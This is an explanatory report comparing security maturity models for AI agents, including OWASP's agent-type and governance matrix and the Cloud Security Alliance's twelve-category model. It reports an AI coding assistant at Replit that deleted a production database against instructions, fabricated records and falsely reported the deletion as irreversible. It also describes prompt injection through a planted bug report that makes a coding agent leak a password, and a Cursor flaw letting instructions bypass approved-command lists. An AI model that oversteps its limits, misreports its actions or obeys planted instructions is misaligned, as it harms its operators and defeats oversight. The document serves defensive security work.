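# Security maturity models for AI agents: identity, tools, runtime guardrails and coding agents

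## What a security maturity model for AI agents measures

A security maturity model is an ordered set of levels describing how well an organisation or product controls a kind of risk. Each level requires certain practices or evidence, and an assessor places the organisation at the highest level whose requirements it meets. Software engineers have used these models since the late 1980s, cybersecurity teams adopted them later, and AI is the newest subject. *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), by Cycode, a company that sells security tools to software teams, counts five AI security models released by standards bodies, training organisations and academic institutions between August 2025 and June 2026.

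An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. It can change files or send messages on someone's behalf, so its owner has to control what it does as well as what it writes. A maturity rating such as "level 3" may describe a company's policies, one agent running in that company, or a particular version of the agent's code, and the evidence for it may range from a questionnaire to recorded test runs.

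### The five levels of the Capability Maturity Model

Most AI security models borrow their levels from the Capability Maturity Model, or CMM. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on it in November 1986, with help from the Mitre Corporation, because the US government wanted a way to assess its software contractors. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, define five levels:

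1. **Initial.** Work is ad hoc, and success depends on individual effort.
2. **Repeatable.** Managers track cost, schedule and functionality, and teams can repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
3. **Defined.** The organisation has a documented standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it.
4. **Managed.** Staff measure the process and the quality of the product in detail, and control both by those numbers.
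5. **Optimizing.** The organisation uses the measurements, and trials of new ideas, to keep improving the process.

Each level from 2 upwards has a set of "key process areas", each with its own goals. An organisation reaches a level only when it satisfies every goal in every area. Level 2 has six areas, including requirements management and configuration management. Level 1 has no requirements, so every organisation starts there.

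Paulk and colleagues warn against skipping levels. A level 1 team can benefit from peer reviews, a level 3 practice. But without the project discipline of level 2, managers tend to cut the reviews as soon as a project falls behind, which is when the team needs them most. Measurement at level 4 also needs the common process of level 3, since figures from projects that work differently are hard to compare. Similarly, a company that buys software to detect unusual agent behaviour before it has a list of its agents will struggle to determine what behaviour is normal.

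The original model's levels are ordinal, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Its top levels were also partly a projection, because so few organisations had reached levels 4 and 5 in 1993 that Paulk and colleagues defined them largely by analogy with other industries. Readers of any new model can fairly ask whether anyone has yet reached its upper levels.

Level names are also unreliable. In 2002, the CMMI Product Team's *CMMI-SW, v1.1*, part of the successor Capability Maturity Model Integration family, moved the name "Managed" from level 4 to level 2 and renamed level 4 "Quantitatively Managed".

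The CMM also made a testable claim that as an organisation moves up the levels, its projects should finish closer to their target dates, vary less around them, and become cheaper and faster. A security model has no measure that is as easy to observe. People waiting for a project can see that it is late, but a year without a known breach may mean good controls, a lack of attackers, or a breach that nobody noticed.

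### One level or a profile

The CMM uses staged scoring, in which an organisation gets a single level and one unmet goal is enough to keep it from reaching the next. The CMMI Product Team kept this rule, so level 3 requires all the goals of the process areas at levels 2 and 3. CMMI also has a "continuous" version, in which assessors rate each process area separately. Microsoft's *Background to Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI)* describes the result as a profile of capabilities. Executives tend to understand a single level better, so there are ways to convert the profile into one.

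The clearest security example of separate scores is the US Department of Energy's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model. It has ten domains, such as identity and access management, and four levels, from 0 (nobody performs the practices) to 3. Levels are cumulative within each domain, so to reach level 2 in one, an organisation must largely or fully implement every level 1 and level 2 practice there, whatever its levels in the other nine.

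Suppose a company is at level 3 for identity and at level 0 for situational awareness, the domain that includes monitoring. The Department of Energy's method reports the two results separately. A staged rule that required the same level in every domain would put the whole company at level 0. An average would be 1.5, which describes neither domain and hides the fact that nobody is monitoring anything. Averaging lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another, even though attackers can target the weaker one.

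A model can also combine the two methods. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) awards one level, or "stripe", for every 12.5 points an agent scores across 40 capabilities. It also sets gates, so an agent that fails to protect its passwords and keys stays at a low level however many points it scores elsewhere. Once its developers fix the fault, the agent receives the level its points had already earned. Naik, Poudel and colleagues let developers earn the other points in any order because they consider agents too different in design for one sequence of improvements to suit them all.

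### Why agents strain older controls

An agent runs a language model in a loop. Naik and colleagues describe an agent as a system that plans, calls tools, reads and writes memory, acts on its environment and decides when to stop. The tool call is the step that has effects. The model produces a request that names a tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software carries it out.

A company might use a coding agent, an AI agent that reads, writes and runs code, to fix bugs. The agent reads bug reports through an MCP server, which offers it tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to external tools and data. It then edits the company's repository, runs the tests and opens a change for a person to review. It does all this with a long-lived access token that one of the developers created for her own use. The token serves here as a non-human identity,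 which is an account, key, token or certificate that software uses to prove its identity.

In a conventional program, a developer writes down the sequence of actions, and a colleague can read it before release. The bug-fixing agent's model instead selects each tool call at run time, based on the text it is given, and some of that text comes from strangers. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will process, and the model follows them instead of treating them only as data. For example, anyone who can file a bug report can add a line telling the agent to open the file that holds the company's database password and paste its contents into the description of the change.

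Older controls may not stop this. The token has permission to read the file and the agent has permission to write a description, but a permission check can't determine whether the developer wanted the file opened. The access log lists her because the token is hers. Code review comes too late if outsiders can see the description as soon as the agent posts it.

This risk explains the interest in runtime guardrails, which check inputs, outputs and actions while the agent runs and can block, change, log or escalate them. Here a guardrail might refuse any read outside the folders that the bug concerns, or hold back a description that contains something resembling a password. A narrower, short-lived token would instead reduce the damage by preventing the agent from reading the file. The two measures complement each other, and maturity models that rate identity and guardrails separately can show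 when a company has only one of them.

Aikido's *owasp top 10 agentic applications*, a security vendor's guide, adds two sources of strain. Agents pick up tools, plugins and other agents while running, so the list of components approved before release may be out of date. They also reuse memory across sessions and users, so a planted instruction can outlast the conversation that introduced it. Naik and colleagues add that the provider of the underlying model can change it without notice, and the agent may then behave differently even though its owner has changed nothing.

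### Risk lists, control catalogues and certificates

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its top-ten lists of security risks. In December 2025 it published one for AI agents. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) numbers the risks ASI01 to ASI10, and the bug-fixing agent is exposed to at least six of them.

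The planted bug report is a case of Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), in which malicious content changes the agent's goal. If the agent then uses its legitimate file tool to do harm, that is Tool Misuse (ASI02). The borrowed token falls under Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), which includes the reuse or leak of credentials that an agent has inherited, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. A compromised MCP server would be an Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerability (ASI04). Running the tests executes code that the agent has just written, which creates a risk of Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) if the code isn't isolated. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) is the risk that the reviewer approves a harmful change because the explanation for it is confident and well written.

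The other four risks matter more for agents that have long memories or work with other agents. They are Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06), Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07), Cascading Failures (ASI08) and Rogue Agents (ASI10), which covers concealment and self-directed action. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident for six of the ten risks, such as the GitHub MCP exploit for the supply chain entry, so the evidence that these risks occur is uneven across the list. Aikido also credits the document with the principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy that its task needs. For the bug-fixing agent, this would mean asking whether it needs to run code unattended before deciding which permissions its token should carry.

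The list includes mitigations but no levels, so a team can work through all ten entries and still not know how well it is doing or what to fix first. A catalogue of controls, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the US standards institute NIST, sets out practices to adopt but also has no levels. A maturity model adds ordered levels, from poor to good.

A certificate differs from a maturity rating because an outside party examines a product or organisation against a fixed standard and vouches for the result. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products, that party is a licensed laboratory. Maturity ratings often involve no outsider. The US DOE estimates that most organisations can rate themselves with its model in a day. Naik and colleagues state that their levels are not certifications and that nobody should use them to accept an agent for deployment.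 The distinction has never been strict, however. From the start, evaluation teams used the CMM to judge the risk of hiring one contractor over another, so a high level could help a contractor win work much as a certificate would.

Self-rating is weak here because a company cannot rate agents it doesn't know it has. Cycode surveyed 400 organisations and reports that all of them had AI-generated code, but only 19% claimed complete visibility into where and how they used AI. Cycode sells tools for this problem, so the figure deserves some caution, but the weakness doesn't depend on it. If the developer never told anyone that she had lent her token to an agent, the security department can't account for that agent when it fills in a questionnaire.

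### Programme, deployment or release

An assessor could rate three different things that involve the bug-fixing agent. The first is the company's security programme, including whether it has rules for tokens, an inventory of agents and trained staff. The second is this deployment, which includes the token, the MCP server, the repository and the reviewer. The third is the agent as its developers released it, before any customer installed it.

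The results can differ. A company with excellent rules may still have one unregistered agent running on a personal token. A carefully built agent, with approval steps and a sandbox for its code, becomes dangerous if a customer switches both off. Naik and colleagues therefore say that rating a release does not establish that a deployment is safe, and that the deployment needs its own hazard analysis. Ratings also need renewing at different intervals. According to Cycode, most frameworks suggest reassessing the organisation every year, whereas a level in *AgentStripes* expires with the next release.

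Two models published in May 2026 rate programmes. The SANS Institute, a training organisation, published its AI Security Maturity Model about a week before the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published one with the same title. OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, published in June 2026, comes closer to rating deployments because it compares each type of agent in use with the quality of the company's oversight. Academic and independent authors also published models in 2026. Mok and colleagues wrote AI-ZTMM, which applies "zero trust", the principle of verifying every request regardless of its source, to an organisation's agents. Acharya proposed the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model (AAGMM), and Anderson proposed the AI Codebase Maturity Model (ACMM). ACMM doesn't fit neatly into any of the three units because it grades how well a codebase supports development with AI. MLCommons, a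 benchmarking consortium, drafted an Agentic Product Maturity Ladder in 2025 that grades a product separately for each task it supports.

| Model | Publisher or author | Date | Unit rated | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Product Maturity Ladder (prototype) | MLCommons | 2025 | Agent product, per task | 6 (R0–R5) |
| SANS model | SANS Institute | May 2026 | Organisation's programme | 5 |
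| CSA AISMM | Cloud Security Alliance | May 2026 | Organisation's programme | 5 |
| Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model | OWASP | June 2026 | Types of agent in use, against oversight | 5 governance levels across 9 adoption tiers |
| AI-ZTMM | Mok and colleagues | 2026 | Organisation's control over its agents | 4 |
| AAGMM | Acharya | 2026 | Organisation's governance of agents | 5 |
| ACMM | Anderson | 2026 | Codebase and its development process | 6 |
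| *AgentStripes* | Naik and colleagues | October 2026 | One released version of an agent | 8 (0–7) |

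## OWASP's matrix of agent types and governance levels

With OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, a company rates each of its agents by type, rates its own governance by level, and looks up the verdict for that pair. The same governance can therefore be adequate for one agent and unacceptable for another.

The model appears in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, from June 2026. The first edition, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 1.0* (2025), came out the previous August. The maturity model is new in the second edition, as are a tracker of real incidents and a section on agent identity, according to Zenity's *AMA Webinar* (2026), a security vendor's announcement of a session with the report's authors. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the first edition catalogued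 plausible threats, while the second has vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breach reports for nearly every category of risk.

### The adoption tiers

Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security and one of the report's leads, introduced the model at a conference in London on 4 June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) gives the definitions of the first six tiers:

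| Tier | Type of agent | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI | Staff adopt AI tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | Vendor-embedded assistant | The vendor controls it fully, and the organisation only uses it |
| AT2 | Platform-integrated | An AI platform works with the organisation's data but cannot execute arbitrary code |
| AT3 | Citizen-developer agent | A user configures flows and prompts on a low-code or no-code platform, and the agent acts on real company data |
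| AT4 | Code-executing agent | The agent writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges |
| AT5 | Custom in-house agent | The organisation built it and controls its identity, tools and boundaries |

Published accounts disagree about how far the scales go. Infosecurity Magazine lists agent types up to AT5 and governance levels up to 3, whereas a Cloud Security Alliance note lists AT0 to AT8 and levels 0 to 4. The longer version is probably the complete one, because Infosecurity Magazine's own summary of the two axes includes multi-agent and federated systems and "adaptive automated enforcement", which are missing from its lists. That summary dates from the launch, so the lists were more likely abridged than overtaken by a later OWASP extension, although Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* also describes version 2.0 with the shorter scales.

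AT6 covers agents that use external MCP servers. Multi-agent systems, and federated systems in which agents from separate organisations work together, would then belong near the top of the scale.

The tiers are based on different properties: AT0 on what the organisation knows about an agent, AT4 on what the agent can do, AT5 on who built it and AT6 on what it connects to. One agent can therefore meet several definitions at once. A higher tier also doesn't always mean greater danger, because an unapproved agent at AT0 may hold credentials for a production system while an approved assistant at AT1 only summarises meetings.

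The report also contains a taxonomy that separates these properties. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026), OWASP sorts agents by role (enterprise, coding, client-facing, personal, or infrastructure and operations), by how developers built them (for example, on a low-code platform), and by how they combine, from single agents to systems whose agents create further agents. Agents in any of these categories may be supervised, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous.

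In this taxonomy, the bug-fixing agent is a single coding agent and roughly semi-autonomous, since it works alone until a person reviews its change. The tier definitions leave out autonomy, although OWASP treats it as a major influence on how much damage an agent can cause. A coding agent that waits for approval before every command and one that runs unattended all night are both AT4.

### The governance levels

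At level 0, the organisation doesn't recognise that agents carry risks beyond those of other AI. Staff experiment without policies or guardrails, their systems keep few logs, and the IT department handles an agent incident like any other fault.

At Level 1, teams experiment without guardrails. They pilot single agents or small workflows under general AI policies, with occasional red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Nobody has set limits on the agents' autonomy, defined which decisions they may make, or decided when they must refer a decision to a person. Responsibility is spread so widely that no one clearly holds it.

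An organisation at level 2 has formal policies that connect each use of agents to the regulations that apply, such as the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, GDPR. A person must take part in high-impact decisions. Governance has a named owner, such as a chief AI officer. The organisation keeps logs, version records and an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), which lists the models, data, libraries and tools that make up an AI system. It still monitors its agents only periodically.

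At level 3, the organisation treats agents as critical infrastructure. It applies stricter controls to riskier workflows and grants autonomy in steps. Dashboards show unusual behaviour as it happens, and staff can pause an agent with a kill switch. The organisation also practises "governance as code", in which software enforces machine-readable policies. For example, to keep the bug-fixing agent out of certain folders, a company at level 2 could write a policy and check the logs later, while at level 3 software would block any attempt to read those folders.

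VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* describes a level 4, "adaptive governance", in which the organisation keeps adjusting its controls as agents, threats and regulations change. It also uses different names for levels 1 and 2 and gives only about a line on each level, so Infosecurity Magazine's fuller wording from the launch is the safer guide to levels 0 to 3.

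That wording is much more specific about oversight than about access, and it has no explicit requirement on passwords, keys or tokens at any level. A company could therefore reach level 2 by appointing an owner, writing policies and keeping logs, even if the bug-fixing agent still ran on a developer's long-lived token and the logs recorded its actions under her name.

OWASP gives advice on identity elsewhere in its work. Fogel recommended short-lived credentials and cryptographic attestation, a technical proof of which agent is making a request, so that staff can trace and limit each action. VPN Central lists what an organisation should settle for each agent, including its owner, its non-human identity, the files and tools it can reach, and whether it needs approval before it acts. OWASP's later guide for builders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), covers access controls and runtime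 protection.

In OWASP's model, level 0 by definition has no runtime guardrails, and level 3 requires automatic enforcement. For highly autonomous agents, Cyber Security News reports that OWASP also recommends circuit breakers, which stop an agent when it crosses a set limit, and deterministic enforcement hooks, which are fixed checks that run regardless of what the language model decides.

The governance scale has no criteria specific to coding agents, even though they account for 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The model covers them under AT4.

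### How a cell gets its verdict

Fogel presented the matrix as a table of green, yellow and red cells. In a green cell, governance matches the deployment. In a yellow cell, the security and governance teams may not have full oversight of the agent. In a red cell, the organisation has deployed the agent without the governance it needs. Fogel advised, "Don't operate in the red cells."

Higher agent tiers require higher governance levels. In the Cloud Security Alliance's version, AT6 and AT7 agents are a "critical gap" at governance levels 0 and 1, and an AT8 agent is marked "do not deploy" at every level below 3. A company at level 2 therefore avoids the critical gap when it connects an agent to an external MCP server, but it should not deploy an AT8 system. Under the Capability Maturity Model, the same company would be at level 2 regardless of which type of agent it deployed.

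A company can get out of a red cell by investing in controls designed for agents, or by reducing the agent's permissions and autonomy until the controls it already has are sufficient. Adding more of the old controls won't necessarily help. Fogel argues that agents work at machine speed, so a team that reviews logs once a month can't catch up by reviewing them once a week. It needs monitoring that detects departures from an agent's normal behaviour and contains them in real time.

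Reducing the agent's powers applies the principle of least agency, and it is often quicker, since a team can change a configuration faster than it can build a monitoring system. However, only some reductions change the agent's tier. If the company requires a person to approve each command, the agent is safer but still AT4, so its position and colour in the matrix stay the same.

### Classifying the bug-fixing agent

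The bug-fixing agent fits at least three tiers. It is AT0 as long as the developer hasn't told anyone that she lent it her token. Once the company approves it, the agent is AT4 because it runs code. If the MCP server that supplies its bug reports belongs to an outside provider, the agent is AT6 as well.

Infosecurity Magazine's account of the method includes no rule for choosing between tiers. However, John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, advised companies to start by finding their most advanced agents and to put the riskiest workloads first. His advice suggests choosing the higher tier, which is also the more cautious choice because the risk from the outside server remains whatever else the agent does.

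If the company is at governance level 1, running an AT6 agent is a critical gap. The company could reach level 2 by giving the agent a named owner, writing policies for it, requiring a person to decide on high-impact actions and adding the external MCP server to its AI-BOM. Or it could disconnect that server and have its own software copy new bug reports into a folder. The agent would then be AT4, and the critical gap identified for AT6 would no longer apply. If the company also moved the test runs to its ordinary build system, so that the agent could edit code but not execute it, the agent would start to resemble AT2.

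Disconnecting the server removes the risk that its operator might turn malicious or be hacked. But strangers still write the bug reports, and an instruction planted in one reaches the language model as easily from a folder as from a server. The company would have lowered the tier without preventing prompt injection.

Help Net Security's article on the report describes a different test that catches this. The researcher Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". The bug-fixing agent has all three, because it can read the database password, it processes text from strangers, and outsiders may be able to see the description it posts. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have any two of these properties without human approval, but requires a person in the loop for all three. Here someone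 would need to check the description before the agent posts it.

A company following Level 2 might not reach the same conclusion. Level 2 requires human involvement in high-impact decisions, and many companies wouldn't consider posting a description high-impact. The trifecta depends on the route data can take, so the description counts as dangerous however minor the action looks.

### One scale for accidents and attacks

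OWASP uses a single governance scale for both AI safety, which deals with harm that a system causes by itself, and AI security, which deals with attackers. It argues that companies can't leave the two to separate teams once an agent acts autonomously on production data.

Help Net Security describes the report's example, which comes from Replit, an online programming platform. In 2025 a coding assistant there deleted a production database, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It then made up thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. No attacker was involved, but one could have used prompt injection to exploit the same permissions that allowed the accident.

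The argument is strongest for prevention, because an agent that lacks permission to delete the database can't delete it by mistake or on an attacker's orders. After an accident, the company may only need to restore data and correct a permission, but after an attack it also has to find out how the attacker got in, replace any stolen credentials and check whether other agents have read the same planted text.

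Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they are facing. Fogel therefore recommended that safety and security teams share monitoring data and incident plans, so that they don't misdiagnose an incident while it is under way. They may also have little time, because some legal reporting deadlines are short. Help Net Security cites a four-hour notification window for major incidents under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, and a 24-hour early warning under NIS2, its wider cybersecurity directive. The Replit assistant's false report is also a reason to keep logs that the agent cannot write to, so that investigators don't have to depend on the agent's account.

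### Shadow AI and the missing inventory

Like other self-ratings, the matrix misses agents that the company doesn't know it has. OWASP's contributors found shadow AI in almost every organisation they examined, according to Help Net Security, and the report cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy to detect it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents*, a survey report on Zenity's website, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Respondents could count only the agents they had noticed, so the true number is probably higher.

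Some of the missing agents are shadow AI, which employees use without formal approval. VPN Central's examples include personal agents, browser assistants, coding tools and automated workflows. Other agents remain after the projects that created them end. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes a survey by the security vendor Cequence and the research firm EMA, in which organisations had abandoned or indefinitely paused 31% of their agent pilots. Many of those pilots had access to real systems, and nobody had removed their credentials.

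OWASP partly anticipates this objection by putting shadow AI at the start of the adoption scale, which makes discovery the first task. But the matrix can't show when that task is complete. A company that has found eight of its ten agents and placed all eight in green cells might believe it is safe, even though the two it missed are the most likely to have no owner and too much access.

Sotiropoulos's comments at the launch offer an answer based on incentives. He called it a vulnerability when people hide or avoid AI use, and argued that careful governance should enable adoption. The developer who lent her token to the bug-fixing agent is more likely to mention it if the company responds by issuing the agent its own token. If the company reprimands her, her colleagues will probably keep quiet about their own agents.

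### Untested levels and unverified claims

Auditors haven't tested the levels, so it is unknown whether companies at level 3 have fewer or less serious incidents than companies at level 1. Finding out would require data from companies that follow the guidance. OWASP had its Top 10 evaluated by a board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, but such reviewers can judge only whether guidance is sensible, not how well it works in practice.

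Differences in incident counts between OWASP's levels would be difficult to interpret. In Gravitee's survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), financial companies had the strongest controls and also the most incidents, with 66% reporting one. This may be because their controls catch incidents that others miss.

If accurate, the survey's answers would also put a large majority of the companies in or near a critical gap in the matrix. Fewer than 1 in 10 had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do, which OWASP requires at level 2. Yet 97% of respondents ran agents that call other agents, which belong high on the adoption scale. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits from alarming results. But if the results are even roughly right, most companies would get the same bad rating, and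 the matrix would be more useful for choosing which agents to restrict first than for comparing companies.

The wording of the levels also lets companies rate themselves generously. Level 3 requires a kill switch but sets no time limit for using it, so a company that takes a day to cut off an agent could still claim to have the control. In Gravitee's survey, 58% of respondents had already needed to revoke an agent's access during an incident, but only 6% could do so within an hour.

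Saleme objects that nobody has to verify such a claim. In his example, two organisations both place themselves at level 3 and so occupy the same cell, although one relies on internal testers and the other has undergone an independent attack test and published reproducible evidence. Saleme contrasts this with SOC 2, a type of audit report on a service provider's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of time.

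He proposes a third axis for the type of evidence, based on an evaluation of payment systems for agents. Its five classes are:

- E1: the evaluator has examined documents or other static material.
- E2: the evaluator has watched how the running system responds to a request on arrival, before any payment settles.
- E3: the evaluator has observed the settlement itself.
- E4: the evaluator has replayed an attack and checked whether its effects persist.
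- E5: the evaluator has confirmed that separate contexts stay isolated, using both positive and negative controls.

Each class limits what the evaluator may claim. Someone with E2 evidence can report that the system refused a bad request, but can't claim that it enforces a spending limit, because enforcement happens at settlement. For the bug-fixing agent, the equivalent of settlement is the moment a tool call takes effect. A policy document that mentions a kill switch would be E1 evidence. To get stronger evidence, a tester could start the agent on a dummy bug, use the switch halfway through and check that neither the agent nor its token can still change the repository.

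The Cequence and EMA survey supports Saleme's concern, although it also comes from a vendor with something to sell. Of the organisations surveyed, 94% trusted that their agents didn't have excessive access, but only 33% enforced this. Saleme's legal argument is now weaker. He expected the EU AI Act to require demonstrable oversight of high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

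Saleme's post has no comments, so it includes no reply from OWASP. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP presented the model as a practical decision tool. That partly answers the criticism, because a company that uses the model to decide which of its own agents to restrict gains nothing by exaggerating its level. It doesn't address the procurement reviews and regulatory inquiries that Saleme has in mind, where a company may benefit from a high rating and the reader can't check it.

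## The Cloud Security Alliance's model of a company's AI security programme

The Cloud Security Alliance's model, the CSA AISMM, rates identity separately, as one of twelve parts of a company's security programme. This makes identity problems harder to overlook than in OWASP's matrix, where a company can reach a high governance level while its bug-fixing agent still uses the token it borrowed from a developer.

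The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) is for security leaders whose companies have already given every employee an AI assistant and approved several agent pilots, sometimes before the security department saw the purchase request. It covers only what AI changes, so the company should already have a general security programme, built on a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, for matters like staff vetting and laptops. It also leaves out how the security team uses AI in its own work.

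Its structure comes from an older model for cloud security. The research firm IANS says in its *Intro to the Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0* (2025) that it developed that model with the firm Securosis and the Cloud Security Alliance.

### Twelve categories and five levels

The twelve categories fall into three domains:

| Domain | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance (GOV) | Policies, decision rights, registers of approved AI uses, training |
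| Foundational | Organization Management (ORG) | Technical enforcement of those policies, discovery of AI systems, isolation that limits damage |
| Foundational | Identity and access management (IAM) | Identities of people and agents, permissions, delegation, credentials |
| Foundational | Security Monitoring (MON) | Logs of prompts, responses, guardrail violations and agent actions, and detection of attacks |
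| Structural | Infrastructure Security and Resilience (INF) | The computers and networks on which AI runs |
| Structural | Model Security (MOD) | Selection, approval, integrity and version control of models |
| Structural | Application Security (APP) | Guardrails, input and output checks, tool and MCP restrictions, human approval |
| Structural | Data Security (DAT) | Training data, access to the documents a model retrieves, data poisoning |
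| Procedural | Risk and Provider Assessment (RSK) | Assessment of AI providers, models and projects |
| Procedural | AI-Supported Development and Supply Chain Security (DEV) | Coding assistants, and AI components in the software supply chain |
| Procedural | Privacy, Compliance and Audit (CMP) | Audit evidence, privacy assessments, licensing |
| Procedural | Incident Response (IR) | Plans for prompt injection, compromised agents and leaks through AI |

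Most companies need to start with the foundational categories. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that if governance and identity don't work, "the rest of the model is mostly aspirational". The structural categories cover individual deployments, and the procedural ones cover the processes that keep AI secure over time. Companies often begin work on all three domains at once but tend to reach maturity in the procedural categories last.

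The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient, and they range from no coordinated AI security at level 1 to a fully automated, self-improving programme at level 5. Each category has one to three "control objectives" at every level from 2 upwards, which makes between 48 and 144 in total. Level 1 has none because a company at that level has no AI-specific security capabilities to assess. The model therefore does not distinguish a company that has done nothing from one that has begun work but not yet met a level 2 objective.

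The result is a profile of twelve levels, which the Cloud Security Alliance expects to differ from category to category. Teams may also be at different levels within one category, since a product team that runs agents in production will probably be ahead of an older business unit that has just switched on an AI assistant.

Each objective also has a label for the types of deployment it applies to. A company may run a model on its own infrastructure (self-hosted), use one through a cloud provider's managed service (PaaS), or call a provider's model directly or as a feature of another product (API/SaaS). A company that only uses API/SaaS can filter out the objectives that don't apply to it. The types describe how a company gets its model, not what the model can do, so the bug-fixing agent and a tool that summarises meetings may both count as API/SaaS, although OWASP's tiers would separate them.

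### How a control objective works

The objectives are in a workbook, and a companion document explains them. Readers must sign in on the Cloud Security Alliance's website to read either one, but the Alliance publicly describes what each entry contains.

Each objective has an identifier that gives its category, level and number. MOD-03.1, for example, is the first objective at level 3 in Model Security. One to three sentences then state the outcome the company should have achieved. The entry also shows whether software can check the objective or a person has to, and which controls in other frameworks relate to it. The companion document adds the evidence an assessor should examine, such as logs, configurations or records of decisions. It also explains in one sentence why a company that meets the objective probably has the wider maturity of the objective's level.

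Suppose a level 3 objective for identity required every agent in production to have its own identity, a named owner and credentials that expire within a day. An assessor could compare the company's list of agents with the records in its identity system, then check the expiry times in the configuration. The rationale might be that no company can meet this objective without an inventory, a standard way to issue credentials and someone who keeps both up to date. The assessor would really want to know about those three things, even though the objective doesn't mention them.

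The bug-fixing agent would fail this objective, but if it is missing from the company's list, the assessor will find that the list and the identity system match.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that a company start with a rough self-assessment of all twelve categories, which should take about 30 minutes. The company then sets a target and a deadline for each category and uses the objectives to identify what is missing. Some level 4 capabilities depend on level 3 in another category. The companion document includes these dependencies only as guidance, so they don't cap a company's level as the gates in *AgentStripes* do.

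### The bug-fixing agent in four categories

The borrowed token belongs under IAM. This category includes non-human identities for agents and MCP tools, the scope of their permissions, how long their credentials last, and "delegation chains", the steps by which one party acts on behalf of another. The company would need to give the bug-fixing agent its own credential and record that the agent was acting for the developer. The Cloud Security Alliance has a separate maturity model that covers agent identities in more depth.

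According to a survey announcement on Business Wire, only 28% of organisations can trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. Only 21% keep a real-time register of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that another 32% have records they don't update in real time, 8% have no register and 9% aren't sure.

MON covers logging the agent's actions, capturing prompts and responses, and sending these records to the software security staff use to look for attacks. For the planted bug report, the action log would show that the agent opened the password file, and the captured prompt would show the text that caused it to. Investigators need both, and they need IAM to be in order, because otherwise the log lists the agent's actions under the developer's name. The company also has to protect the log, since the captured text may include the password.

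The controls most likely to stop the attack are in APP, where the Cloud Security Alliance lists guardrails, input and output validation, restrictions on tools and MCP, and enforced human approval. Its example guardrails, such as Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety, mainly filter text, so limits on which files the agent can open would fall under the tool restrictions. Human approval can fail. For example, Cycode cites CVE-2026-22708, a vulnerability in the coding tool Cursor that could let instructions to an agent bypass the list of approved commands. An assessor who checks only that approval is turned on would miss such a flaw.

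DEV covers the agent as a development tool. It includes coding assistants, the AI-BOM, the scanning of software libraries, and checks in the build system. Even without a planted bug report, the bug-fixing agent could install malicious code. Cycode cites research presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, in which about 20% of the packages that code-generating models recommended didn't exist. Attackers register the names that models commonly invent and publish malicious code under them. If the agent installs such a package and then runs the tests, the malicious code may run before any reviewer has seen the change. Scanning the list of packages only after the agent submits its work would be too late to prevent this. The company would need to block unknown packages or isolate the test run, and isolation partly falls under APP and INF.

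Other categories also apply. ORG covers the search for unapproved agents, RSK covers the assessment of the MCP server's operator, and MOD covers pinning a model version so that the provider can't change it unannounced. A company might reach level 3 in MON and level 2 in IAM, APP and DEV, and each team could use these results to see what to work on. The results wouldn't show whether the company should keep the agent running, which OWASP's matrix is meant to help determine. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts this limit. It designed the objectives for the programme, though companies can also apply them to a single deployment.

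The split can also leave gaps in responsibility. The application security team may see the bug-fixing agent as a developer tool and leave it to whoever handles DEV. That person may focus on libraries and build systems, because the public summary of the categories puts tool restrictions under APP. Someone still has to be responsible for the whole agent, and the twelve-part profile doesn't identify who that is.

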